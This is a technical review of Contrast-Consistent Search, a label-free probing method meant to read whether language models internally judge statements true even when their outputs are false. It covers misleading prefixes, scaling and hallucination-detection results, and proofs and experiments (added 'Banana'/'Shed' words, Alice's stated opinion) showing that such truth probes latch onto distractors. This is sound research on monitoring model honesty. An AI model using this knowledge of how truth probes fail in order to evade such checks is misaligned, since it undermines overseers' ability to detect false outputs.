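CCS is most useful if it keeps working when a model's output is false, so Burns and colleagues tried to make models produce false outputs. They began each prompt with seven questions and absurd answers. In two of these answers, the square root of a banana is 42 and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates this text should answer the real question wrongly too.

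The prefix had a large effect only on UnifiedQA. These are the accuracies for that model in per cent:

| Method | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS on the encoder | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| CCS on the decoder | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Contrast PCA | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| BSS | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Labelled probe | 89.8 | 90.1 |

Zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points, while CCS on the encoder became slightly more accurate. The labelled probe's accuracy hardly changed, so the prefix made the output less accurate but left the information in the encoder intact.

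When CCS was applied to the decoder, the half of the model that generates the output, it lost 7.5 points, nearly as many as zero-shot. The robustness therefore depends on reading the activations before the prefix has degraded them, and not only on CCS itself. A decoder-only model has no separate encoder, although its middle layers might serve the same purpose.

On the other five models, the misleading prompts changed zero-shot accuracy by about 3 points at most, and on GPT-J it went up. Because the prompts failed to mislead these models, the results can't show that CCS withstands misleading prompts. On DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points, while zero-shot lost 0.8.

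Burns and colleagues doubted that the prefix works by misleading the model, because the models behaved similarly when they replaced the absurd answers with correct ones. The prefix may affect the models more by making the prompts unlike their training text than by being false.

The team also looked at the words to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability as answers to questions about movie reviews. Without the prefix, the top words were "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, most of the top words were unrelated to the review, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. The team counted this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. But an irrelevant number is not a false claim about a review, and if UnifiedQA had learned from the prefix to pick wrong answers, its accuracy on two-way questions should have dropped below 50 per cent. It was still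 71 per cent. The test is therefore better evidence that CCS can work when a prefix distracts the model than that it can find the truth when the model gives false answers.

### Why GPT-J did badly

Burns acknowledged in 2022 that CCS still sometimes scored at chance level and that it seemed less consistent on autoregressive (decoder-only) models. He said the team did not understand why very well and had not tried hard to fix the problem. Fry and colleagues got a similar result on GPT-Neo, so the problem was not limited to GPT-J.

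GPT-J scored low for two reasons. Its labelled probe reached only 78.1 per cent, the lowest of the six models, and CCS recovered only 42 per cent of that probe's gain over chance. If CCS had recovered 81 per cent, as it did on UnifiedQA, it would have scored 72.7 per cent. So of the 20-point difference in CCS accuracy between UnifiedQA and GPT-J, about 9 points come from the probe's lower accuracy and 11 from CCS recovering less of the probe's gain.

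Contrast PCA scored 60.8 per cent on GPT-J and BSS 61.9, almost the same as CCS, so the activations and prompts, which all three methods use, are more likely than the CCS loss to have limited the search. Such a result doesn't require a decoder-only design, since RoBERTa, an encoder model, has nearly the same ceiling and the same share.

Burns and colleagues note that CCS can work only if the model can evaluate whether a text is true and does so while processing it. GPT-J may often have failed to meet one or both conditions, since its calibrated zero-shot accuracy was only 56 per cent. All these scores also measure agreement with the correct answer, so a probe that perfectly recovered the model's evaluations would still score badly if those evaluations were often wrong.

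GPT-J's weakness is a good explanation for its low ceiling, but not for the 16-point gap between CCS and the labelled probe. T5's zero-shot accuracy was hardly better than GPT-J's, yet CCS recovered 62 per cent of T5's ceiling. The gap may instead reflect GPT-J's lack of practice in answering questions. The comparison of T5 with UnifiedQA supports this, because UnifiedQA's extra training helped CCS about twice as much as it helped the labelled probe.

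The 2022 results used activations from the last layer, but on GPT-J the middle layers gave only very slightly better CCS accuracy. Later experiments also suggest that choosing a better layer is not enough to make CCS accurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS accuracy varies significantly by layer, but even the best layer, chosen using labels, gave only 67 per cent on GSM8K (school maths), 63 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 53 on Alpaca (judgements of chatbot responses).

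The last few tokens seem to affect CCS's accuracy more than the choice of layer does. Follow-up tests on GPT-J used only datasets that a labelled probe could classify with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Adding a full stop after the answer made no difference to CCS, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" could make it much less accurate at the last layer. These additions did not affect the labelled probe on GPT-J, or CCS on UnifiedQA. Truth was therefore still easy to read from GPT-J's activations at the last token, but CCS found a direction that tracked something else.

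Given this sensitivity, a coding error specific to GPT-J may matter. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of faults in the team's first public code, reports that the code appended a space and an end-of-text marker where it should have appended nothing. If the marker came after the answer, CCS read the activations at the marker instead of at the answer. If the published results came from the same code, GPT-J's figures may be too low for both CCS and the labelled probe, which would have used the same activations.

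Overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason CCS did worse on GPT-J than on UnifiedQA. GPT-J's activations contain 4,096 numbers each, four times as many as UnifiedQA's, which made CCS more likely to overfit, but contrast PCA is less prone to overfitting and did no better.

Another possibility is that the search often got stuck at a poor solution. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset, and that on some datasets its accuracy depends on the random starting point. But ten runs on IMDB reviews with GPT-J all found roughly similar directions, so failed runs don't seem to be the problem there. IMDB is one of the easier datasets, however.

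### Attempts to repair the method

In 2023, Bashkansky et al. studied why CCS performed poorly on autoregressive models and improved its performance, replicating an earlier result by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI. This suggests that at least part of GPT-J's shortfall came from how the team applied CCS, and that a decoder-only design does not rule out better results.

They also studied prompts with several worked examples. These examples show a base model what kind of answer should come next, which UnifiedQA had learned through fine-tuning. If the examples help CCS, that would support the idea that GPT-J's problem was too little training on answering questions.

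Their other addition was an early-exit baseline, which takes the model's answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Zero-shot accuracy is a weak comparison when a probe reads an earlier part of the model, as CCS did with UnifiedQA's encoder, because CCS might score higher only because the later layers turn right answers into wrong ones. The early-exit baseline shows how much of the advantage comes from reading an earlier layer and how much comes from CCS's search.

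EleutherAI also rewrote the CCS software as a package, described in *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025). The package uses a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the probe's weights to lower the loss. The original code used Adam, which takes many small steps. The package uses LBFGS, which also estimates how the loss curves and so can choose better steps. The stated benefit is faster training. A better optimiser could also help runs that get stuck, but not where a wrong direction has a lower loss than the right one.

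The package also adds Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one learned number and adds another before converting the result to a probability. Laurito and colleagues use it to remove the sign ambiguity, since a negative multiplier reverses the probe's answers. Platt scaling normally requires labelled examples. Reversing the answers also can't improve a probe's accuracy much when that accuracy is near 50 per cent.

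## Accuracy as decoder-only models grow

CCS did poorly on GPT-J and GPT-Neo, but later experiments suggest that it fails only on weak decoder-only models, at least on easy material. On short factual statements, CCS works about as well as labelled probes in Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. But when researchers used it to find the mistakes in a model's own answers, it scored only a little above chance, even at 70 billion parameters.

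### How the ceiling rises

Wu and Wei trained supervised probes on 20 base models: the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and 13 newer models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. For each model, they varied the number of labels from 32 to a million. Each false statement used an answer that was true of someone else, so the task was hard to solve from the wording alone. On many public datasets, probes can infer the label from the wording, so they score near-perfectly with few labels, leaving little room to see an effect of model size.

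They compared a linear probe that reads the last token at a single layer, as a CCS probe does, with a probe that reads every layer at every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352.

With enough labels, the error (1 minus AUROC) settled at a floor that depends on model size:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at 1 billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls as N grows. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 with true and false statements, the best fit was A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling in size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, which is the 14 per cent fall mentioned earlier. All seven models were within 0.012 of the curve.

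A formula with two free constants can often fit seven points, so a better test is to predict the error of a model left out of the fit. The team fitted its formulas to the smallest models in a family, always at least three, and used them to predict the error of the next larger one. Over six tasks and three families, 72 per cent of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97 per cent within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54 per cent of cases. A difference of 0.02 is still substantial for the largest models, whose error can be as low as 0.06.

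The number of labels matters too. For D labels, the error of the all-layer probe is roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + [0.5 − E(N)] × B / (B + D√N)

The error starts at 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, and falls towards the floor E(N) as D grows. It falls faster for larger models because D is multiplied by √N. For true and false statements on Qwen2.5, B is 3,400.

Studies of CCS often train their labelled probe on only a few hundred questions. With 1,200 labelled texts, the formula gives an error of about 0.44 for the 0.5B model and 0.17 for the 72B model, compared with floors of 0.18 and 0.06. A small training set therefore understates the ceiling at every size, and by far the most for small models. CCS would then seem to recover too large a share of the ceiling in small models, and that share could appear to fall with size even if the search had not changed. These figures are specific to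 the all-layer probe, but single-layer probes also needed fewer labels on larger models.

These results come from probes whose directions were found using labels, so they don't show that a search without labels would find the same directions. Even with the 72B model's error of 0.056, CCS could score at chance on the same activations.

The ceiling also rises for properties other than truth. Error fell as a power of model size on all five other tasks, which included detecting harmful requests and policy violations. In a larger model, a label-free method therefore has a clearer truth signal to find and, very likely, clearer alternatives. Which one it finds depends on how much each contributes to the variation in the activations, which Wu and Wei did not measure.

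### What stands out in Llama-2 at three sizes

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked at what varies most in the activations of Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote short statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions with "not" and compound versions with "and" or "or". The statements were easy, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so the models very likely had the knowledge to classify them as true or false.

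To find where in the model to look, the team first gave Llama-2-13B two statements about cities, one marked TRUE and one marked FALSE, followed by the unmarked statement that Chicago is in Canada. Then they ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and copied activations from that run into the first, one token and one layer at a time. If a copied activation made the output "TRUE" more likely, it carried information that the model used for its answer.

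Three places had a strong effect: the name of the city, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark chose the end of the statement as the place most likely to represent its truth value. For most later experiments, they read the activations at the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13B model. They used statements already known to be true or false to choose this token and layer, so the choice depended on labels.

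They then computed the top principal components of the activations at the full stop, using plain statements without the TRUE and FALSE examples. This is not the same as contrast PCA, which uses the differences between paired texts, but it also looks for the directions of greatest variance. On statements that compare numbers, the three models gave three different pictures:

- In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
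- In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did so in opposite directions. A probe that gave high scores to true "larger than" statements would give high scores to false "smaller than" statements.
- In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction, with the true ones on the same side.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth itself. They explain the intermediate stage with a second feature that matches truth on one set of statements and is its opposite on another. For example, a feature for whether the first number is larger would match truth for "larger than" statements and reverse it for "smaller than" statements. If this feature varies more than truth does, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two sets. If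 truth varies more, they separate in the same direction, and if both vary strongly, the two directions can be close to perpendicular.

For cities, the second feature might be how closely two names are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether a statement says Beijing is in China or denies it. In the 13B model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in later layers, and the same in still later ones. Going deeper into one model therefore had an effect similar to using a larger model. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a layer deep enough in one model may be too early in another.

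Contrast pairs should protect CCS against this kind of feature. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" contain the same numbers in the same order, so subtracting one statement's activations from the other's should remove most of what they encode about the numbers alone and keep what they encode about truth.

Subtraction is not always enough in the smallest model, though. Schouten and Bloem's contrast PCA failed on number comparisons at the full stop in Llama-2-7B. The activations there encoded truth, but other properties varied more than truth did.

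### CCS beside labelled probes

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a probe trained on one narrow topic works on others. They compared CCS with logistic regression and with a simpler labelled method, mass-mean probing, which uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one:

w = (average activation of true statements) − (average activation of false statements)

The team paired the statements for CCS, matching each statement about a city with its negation and each "larger than" statement with the corresponding "smaller than" statement. CCS could therefore use the fact that one statement in each pair was true, but had no labels showing which one. The team trained each probe on 80 per cent of its dataset and tested it on the whole of each dataset not used to train it.

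All three kinds of probe transferred better in larger models. In the 7B model, mass-mean probing did worse than CCS and logistic regression, but in the 13B and 70B models the three did about equally well. With all three methods, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy in both larger models.

On that test, CCS gained more than 45 of a possible 50 points, or over 90 per cent of the maximum gain. On GPT-J, it averaged 42 per cent of the maximum gain across a set of harder tasks, with a separate probe for each. So a decoder-only design does not in itself prevent CCS from working. The comparison cannot separate the effect of better models from that of easier statements.

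The labelled probes, logistic regression and mass-mean probing, also transferred better when their training data included both statements about cities and their negations, mainly because they then did better on other negated statements. CCS always trains on such pairs, so a fair comparison uses labelled probes trained on both statements and negations.

One rival explanation is that the probes detect whether text is probable rather than whether it is true. The correlation between truth and the probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.95 for the Spanish translations but −0.89 for the negated ones, because the model still gives the correct translation a high probability after "does not mean", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict. Text probability therefore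 can't account for a probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements.

As Marks and Tegmark point out, the experiment can't separate truth from what most people believe, because it tests undisputed facts such as the location of Beijing. For the original purpose of CCS, this is the most important distinction. The trend with size is also based on three models from one family, with none between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

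### Whether the directions affect the output

A direction can separate true from false statements without affecting the model's answers. To test whether a probe's direction affects them, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations at the end of a statement and measured the effect on the output. The prompt contained two Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE and ended with a third for the model to mark. They added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it raised the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement.

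An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and 1 means the model marked false statements as true with as much confidence as it normally marks true ones, or the reverse. The table shows the effects for probes trained on pairs of opposites, none of which involved Spanish.

| Training pairs | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
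| Cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Numbers | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The CCS direction from number comparisons had almost no effect on the 13B model's answers about Spanish words, but a large effect on the 70B model's answers. Its accuracy on those words was above 95 per cent in both models, so high accuracy did not mean that the direction had much effect on the output. Logistic regression improved by about as much as CCS, so the cause is probably a change in the models' activations rather than the label-free search.

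Large effects also don't prove that a direction encodes truth. A mass-mean direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, even though it is a poor guide to truth in general. This may be because, for Spanish translations, the likely statements are nearly the same as the true ones.

### Finding mistakes in a model's own answers

Catching errors in practice is a harder task for CCS. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers. Its 17 datasets cover question answering, summarising, mathematics, code and using software tools. Each model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini marked them as correct or hallucinated by checking them against reference answers. Detectors had to score hallucinated answers higher than correct ones.

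Averaged over the 17 datasets, CCS had an AUROC of 0.567 on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.574 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.603 on Qwen3-8B and 0.604 on Qwen3-14B, where guessing would score 0.5. All the models were instruction-tuned. For CCS, the benchmark uses the last layer for which it has activations by default. It keeps the run with the lowest loss out of ten and uses the training labels to set the sign.

CCS accuracy hardly changed between the two Qwen3 models, which are the better pair for comparing sizes because they belong to the same generation. But the larger model has 14 billion parameters, less than twice the smaller model's 8 billion, and Wu and Wei's labelled probes improved only modestly even when model size doubled.

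Li and colleagues also ran seven of the datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives averages over those seven datasets for the three Llama models. Perplexity, a simple baseline, measures how improbable the answer was under the model that wrote it. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on labeled activations, taken from the last layer by default.

| Model | CCS | Perplexity | SAPLMA (labelled) |
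|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.9 | 71.8 | 75.7 |

CCS did best on the largest model. With SAPLMA as the ceiling and AUROC in place of accuracy in the formula for the share, CCS recovered 22 per cent at 3 billion parameters, 15 per cent at 8 billion and 39 per cent at 70 billion. The shares are similar, at 22, 17 and 34 per cent, when the ceiling is MIND, another labelled detector in the benchmark.

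More than half of the gain between 8 and 70 billion parameters comes from one dataset, HaluEval-QA, where CCS rose from 52.2 to 72.9. Without it, the averages for the three models are 55.9, 54.9 and 57.8. The next largest gain, from 54.4 to 65.4, was on the programming test HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the benchmark uses a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 33 answers. The AUROC of random guessing would typically vary by about 10 points between samples of that size.

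The scores near 50 also need care, because Li and colleagues list more than 1,000 detector scores for individual datasets and none is below 50, although many of the detectors are close to chance. Some of these scores should have fallen below 50 if each detector's sign had been fixed in advance. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark reports the score for whichever sign does better on the test data, regardless of which sign the training labels indicated.

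If so, guessing would average more than 50% accuracy, with about 53% on a balanced test set of 200 answers and about 58% on the 33 answers from HumanEval. This would account for much of CCS's accuracy on the two smaller Llama models.

Even taken at face value, the CCS scores are low. Perplexity scored more than 11 points higher than CCS at every size. Like CCS, it needs no labels, and it doesn't require a search for a direction, so CCS would not be the first choice for this task at any of these sizes. In the 2022 experiments, CCS had beaten the model's own output by an average of 4 points, but there it was applied to two answers that the experimenters supplied.

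Unlike Wu and Wei's probes, the labelled detector did not improve steadily with size on the hallucination benchmark, probably because the task changes with the model. Wu and Wei used the same statements for every model, whereas each model in the benchmark produces its own mistakes. A 70B model makes fewer simple errors, so its remaining errors may be harder to detect. Truth may therefore become easier to read as models grow, even if accuracy on such a benchmark does not rise steadily.

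Better models could also make the data less suitable for CCS. If one text in each contrast pair calls the model's answer right and the other calls it wrong, a more accurate model produces a less balanced set of pairs. Subtracting the group averages would then remove more of the truth signal, unless the experimenters used labels to balance the data.

Using the default layer, which is the last one, may also have lowered CCS's accuracy, since the last layer was not the best one for some of the 2022 models. But SAPLMA scored 76 or more on the last layer of the two smaller Llama models, so much of the information was available there, even though CCS did not recover it.

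### Harmful and safe statements

CCS looks more sensitive to size in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2026). Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal tested it on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as a stereotype about women as leaders with a statement that women lead effectively in many fields. In one dataset, the statements in each pair differed only by a negation. They added "Yes" and "No" to every statement, trained CCS on these texts, and measured how well it separated harmful from safe statements at every layer.

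In the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, CCS reached 62.5 per cent accuracy in 19 per cent of the layers and 75 per cent accuracy in 1.6 per cent. In the seven larger models, it reached 62.5 per cent in 52 per cent of the layers and 75 per cent in 28 per cent. CCS therefore depended much less on choosing the right layer in the larger models.

Size is not the only possible cause of this large difference. The small group contains versions of BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, while the large group contains Llama 3 8B and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The larger models are also newer, and four of the seven had extra training to follow instructions or to detect unsafe content. Within the large group, the versions with extra training had higher accuracy than the base models.

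All of the large models are decoder-only. Among the small models, the median accuracies of encoder and decoder layers were less than 1 point apart. This is some evidence that encoders are not inherently better suited to CCS, although most of these layers separated the statements so poorly that there was little room for a difference.

Harmfulness also differs from truth. Many harmful stereotypes are false, so a truth direction could separate the pairs, but so could a direction that tracks hostile language or negative sentiment. The random probes on DeBERTa showed that sentiment is easy to pick up by accident. The pairs that differ only by a negation control for topic, and the word "not" appears in about half of the statements on each side, but these pairs still can't show whether CCS found truth, approval or harm. Sadiekh and colleagues present the method as a test of alignment rather than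 a truth detector.

### Comparing scores between studies

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also reports three CCS scores, but its description of the CCS baseline does not name the model. The paper's main experiments, which test a method that searches for consistent labels instead of a direction, used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths problems and the 70B version for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. This table compares the CCS scores with those from the two studies above.

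| Study | Models | What CCS had to separate | Layer | Sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct and hallucinated answers, 17 datasets | Last available | Training labels | AUROC 56.7, 57.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | The same | Last available | Training labels | AUROC 60.3, 60.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | The same, 7 datasets | Last available | Training labels | AUROC 59.9 |
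| Sadiekh and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and 9B | Harmful and safe statements | Every layer | No rule given | Accuracy of 75% or more in 28% of layers |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* | Probably Llama 3.1 8B | Correct and incorrect maths solutions | Best on the test | Better of the two | Accuracy 67% |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* | Probably Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA; Alpaca | Best on the test | Better of the two | Accuracy 63%; 53% |

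These results can't be used to compare accuracy across model sizes, because the maths problems, the misconceptions and the chatbot responses are different tasks. This applies even to the last two rows, where the smaller model has the highest accuracy if the guesses about the models are right. Fine-tuning on correct labels, which makes more powerful use of them than a probe does, reached 78 per cent on the maths problems and 92 per cent on TruthfulQA. CCS gained 60 per cent as much over chance as fine-tuning did on the maths problems and 31 per cent as much on TruthfulQA. The drop could come from the larger model, the task, or how well fine-tuning works on each task.

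How the layer and sign are chosen also affects the scores, especially near chance. For Alpaca, the reported score is the best over all layers and both signs on 933 test questions. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. If the predictions from each layer were random and independent, the best score would average about 54 per cent. Neighbouring layers tend to agree, which lowers that average, but an accuracy of 53 per cent is still little evidence that CCS found anything.

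Some uses of labels are easy to miss. *How well do truth probes generalise*, which includes unsupervised probes, uses labels to set the sign and also to reduce the questions in some datasets to one true and one false answer. Reducing the answers balances the data and gives CCS cleaner pairs than it would have without labels. Two studies can therefore both describe a method as unsupervised but differ in how much they help it with labels.

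Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the cut-off, so a difference of a few points between an AUROC in one study and an accuracy in another has no clear meaning. Centring helps to put the cut-off in the right place when the classes are balanced, but a model's own answers are usually not balanced.

Such details can't explain the large gap between Marks and Tegmark's results and the low scores in the table. CCS classified Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy in Llama-2-13B, while on a newer 70B model it averaged an AUROC of about 60 at finding mistakes. The most plausible reason is the difference in material. Marks and Tegmark's statements had a fixed form, a clear truth value and an exact opposite. In the 70B test, the answers ranged from single facts to computer programs, and properties such as length, style and difficulty could vary along with correctness. The differences between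 model sizes in these experiments were all much smaller than this gap.

A clean test of size would run CCS on every model in one family, with the same statements, the same number of pairs, and layers at the same relative depth. It would set the sign with a few labelled examples from outside the test set and report results for random probes alongside CCS. The seven Qwen2.5 models would suit this test well because Wu and Wei have already measured how well labelled probes do on them, and their statements come in pairs, one true and one false.

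## Why the search can settle on something other than truth

A probe can have a perfect CCS loss and still be useless for identifying true answers. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any way of sorting the questions into two groups can fit the loss equally well. They then added irrelevant words and opinions to the prompts. In a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and contrast PCA often detected the added words or opinions instead of the right answer.

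### What the loss leaves open

Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for the questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose that a probe gives

p+ = h and p− = 1 − h

Substituting these values into the two penalties gives

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

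The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. No probe can do better, since neither penalty can be negative. The probe's answer to each question is ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so it says "Yes" to exactly those questions with an even number of letters. (The logistic function never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only get close to zero loss.)

The proof works whatever the property is. There are 2^600 ways to sort 600 questions into two groups, and for each one there is a probe with the best possible loss.

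A related theorem covers probes whose loss is not perfect. For any probe and any list of desired answers, a second probe gives those answers with the same consistency loss. This second probe keeps the original outputs where they already give the desired answer. Elsewhere, it replaces p+ with 1 − p+ and p− with 1 − p−, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss is the square of p+ + p− − 1, and the replacement changes only the sign of that expression, so the square stays the same.

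The original confidence loss can change when each output p is replaced with 1 − p, because it is low only when an output is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version, which squares the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. The replacement only reorders these four numbers. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The total loss, including the consistency loss, stays at 0.02 with the symmetric version but falls from 0.05 to 0.02 with the original.

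The original CCS loss has the same weakness, because swapping p+ and p− on any single question leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore leaves the sign undetermined for each question separately, not just for the probe as a whole. Only the form of the probe and the content of the activations link the signs across questions.

Farquhar and colleagues say that both theorems prove such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can produce the required outputs or that training would find it. A linear probe can't recover the number of letters in new questions unless the activations carry that information. Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features in a model would be both easy to read and consistent. The theorems don't refute this, but they show that the loss gives no reason to believe it.

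### When a linear probe can fit any answers

The paper does not work out when a linear probe could produce arbitrary answers, so this report derives the conditions below using only standard linear algebra.

With N questions there are 2N texts, and so 2N activation vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any list of 2N target scores, some weights w give exactly those scores. The probe can therefore track the property h by scoring the "Yes" text 5 and the "No" text −5 wherever h is 1, and the reverse wherever h is 0. The probabilities are then 0.993 and 0.007, and the loss is below 0.0001.

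Centring slightly restricts the scores the probe can give. After the subtraction, the "Yes" vectors add up to zero, so their scores (before adding the constant b) must too. The same holds for the "No" vectors. If the original vectors were linearly independent, these are the only two restrictions. When half of the questions have the property, the probe can satisfy both by giving the "Yes" texts scores of 5 for those questions and −5 for the others, with the signs reversed for the "No" texts. When three quarters have it, the probe can use 5 and −15 instead.

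A linear probe can therefore still separate the training questions by any property that only some of them have. Centring rules out only the shortcut it was designed to block, which is giving the same answer to every question. Always answering "Yes" with low loss would require high scores for all the "Yes" texts and low scores for all the "No" texts, but after centring both groups have the same average score, b.

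At most d vectors of d numbers each can be linearly independent, which corresponds to d/2 contrast pairs. This limit is 512 pairs for Pythia's 410M model and 2,560 for the 12B model, so CCS can overfit more easily in wider models and on small training sets. Schouten and Bloem note that probing datasets are often small enough that the activations have more dimensions than there are samples. Real activations may also be nearly linearly dependent, in which case some answers require very large weights and are harder to reach in training.

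A probe can fit 600 training questions by memorising a random sorting of them, but that sorting gives it no way to classify new questions. Adding training questions soon makes such memorisation impossible. But more questions don't help if the activations encode some other property that fits the loss as well as truth does. The paper's experiments are about such properties.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested T5-11B, which was also in the 2022 experiments, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it further trained to follow instructions. They also tested Chinchilla-70B, a decoder-only model with 70 billion parameters. They used the encoder's output for the two T5 models and layer 30 of 80 for Chinchilla.

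They compared CCS and contrast PCA with k-means, which here split the contrast-pair differences into two clusters around central points. The comparison also included random probes and a probe trained with labels. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

The ordinary IMDB prompt shows a movie review and ends by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". In the altered version, the team added "Banana" to the end for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a pair got the same word, so the word gave no information about the answer.

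All three label-free methods did well on Chinchilla with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment dropped to chance with the added words. Contrast PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. The CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, split into two groups, and a substantial number detected the added word with 100 per cent accuracy.

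This result is puzzling at first, because a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same probability and so have a high consistency loss. But a combination of the added word and the answer does fit the loss. Score "positive" and "Banana" as 1, score "negative" and "Shed" as −1, and multiply:

| End of the text | Answer | Added word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
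| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The product has opposite values for the two texts in each pair, as CCS requires. It averages zero over all "positive" texts and over all "negative" texts, so centring does not remove it. Subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one leaves 2 for every "Banana" review and −2 for every "Shed" review, so a probe along this direction detects the added word.

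This only works if the activations contain a separate direction for the product, because no weighted sum of the two middle columns equals the last one. The logical form of this product is called XOR, or "exclusive or". *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) reports that linear probes could read many such combinations, including some with no obvious use. One proposed explanation is interference, where a model computes one property slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. Another is that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers can use them.

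According to the same discussion, truth also has this form when it is measured with contrast pairs. A text is true if the answer it ends in, "positive" or "negative", matches the sentiment of the review, so truth is the product of the answer and the sentiment. A stronger form of centring that removed all such products would also remove truth.

The added word also changed which token the team read. In the ordinary prompt the last token is the answer, but in the altered one it is "Banana" or "Shed". On GPT-J, extra words after the answer could lower CCS's accuracy even when they were the same for every question. Some of the drop in accuracy on sentiment may have the same cause, and adding "Banana" to every review would have helped test this. The change of token would not explain why so many probes learned to detect the word perfectly.

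The pattern was similar on BoolQ, although CCS was already inaccurate there. On DBpedia, the right answer still varied more than the added word in Chinchilla's activations, so contrast PCA and k-means kept finding the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. Which feature a method finds therefore seems to depend on how much each feature varies.

### Alice's stated opinion

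Real data rarely contains anything as artificial as the two random words, so the team also tried a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on movie reviews whom everyone copies. After the review, the team added a sentence saying that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The text ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

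On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS results no longer split into two groups. A plot of the top three principal components showed two large clusters, one for each opinion, with smaller groupings inside them for the actual sentiment. The activations therefore still encoded the sentiment, but they varied less with it than with Alice's opinion. Results were similar at the other Chinchilla layers tested.

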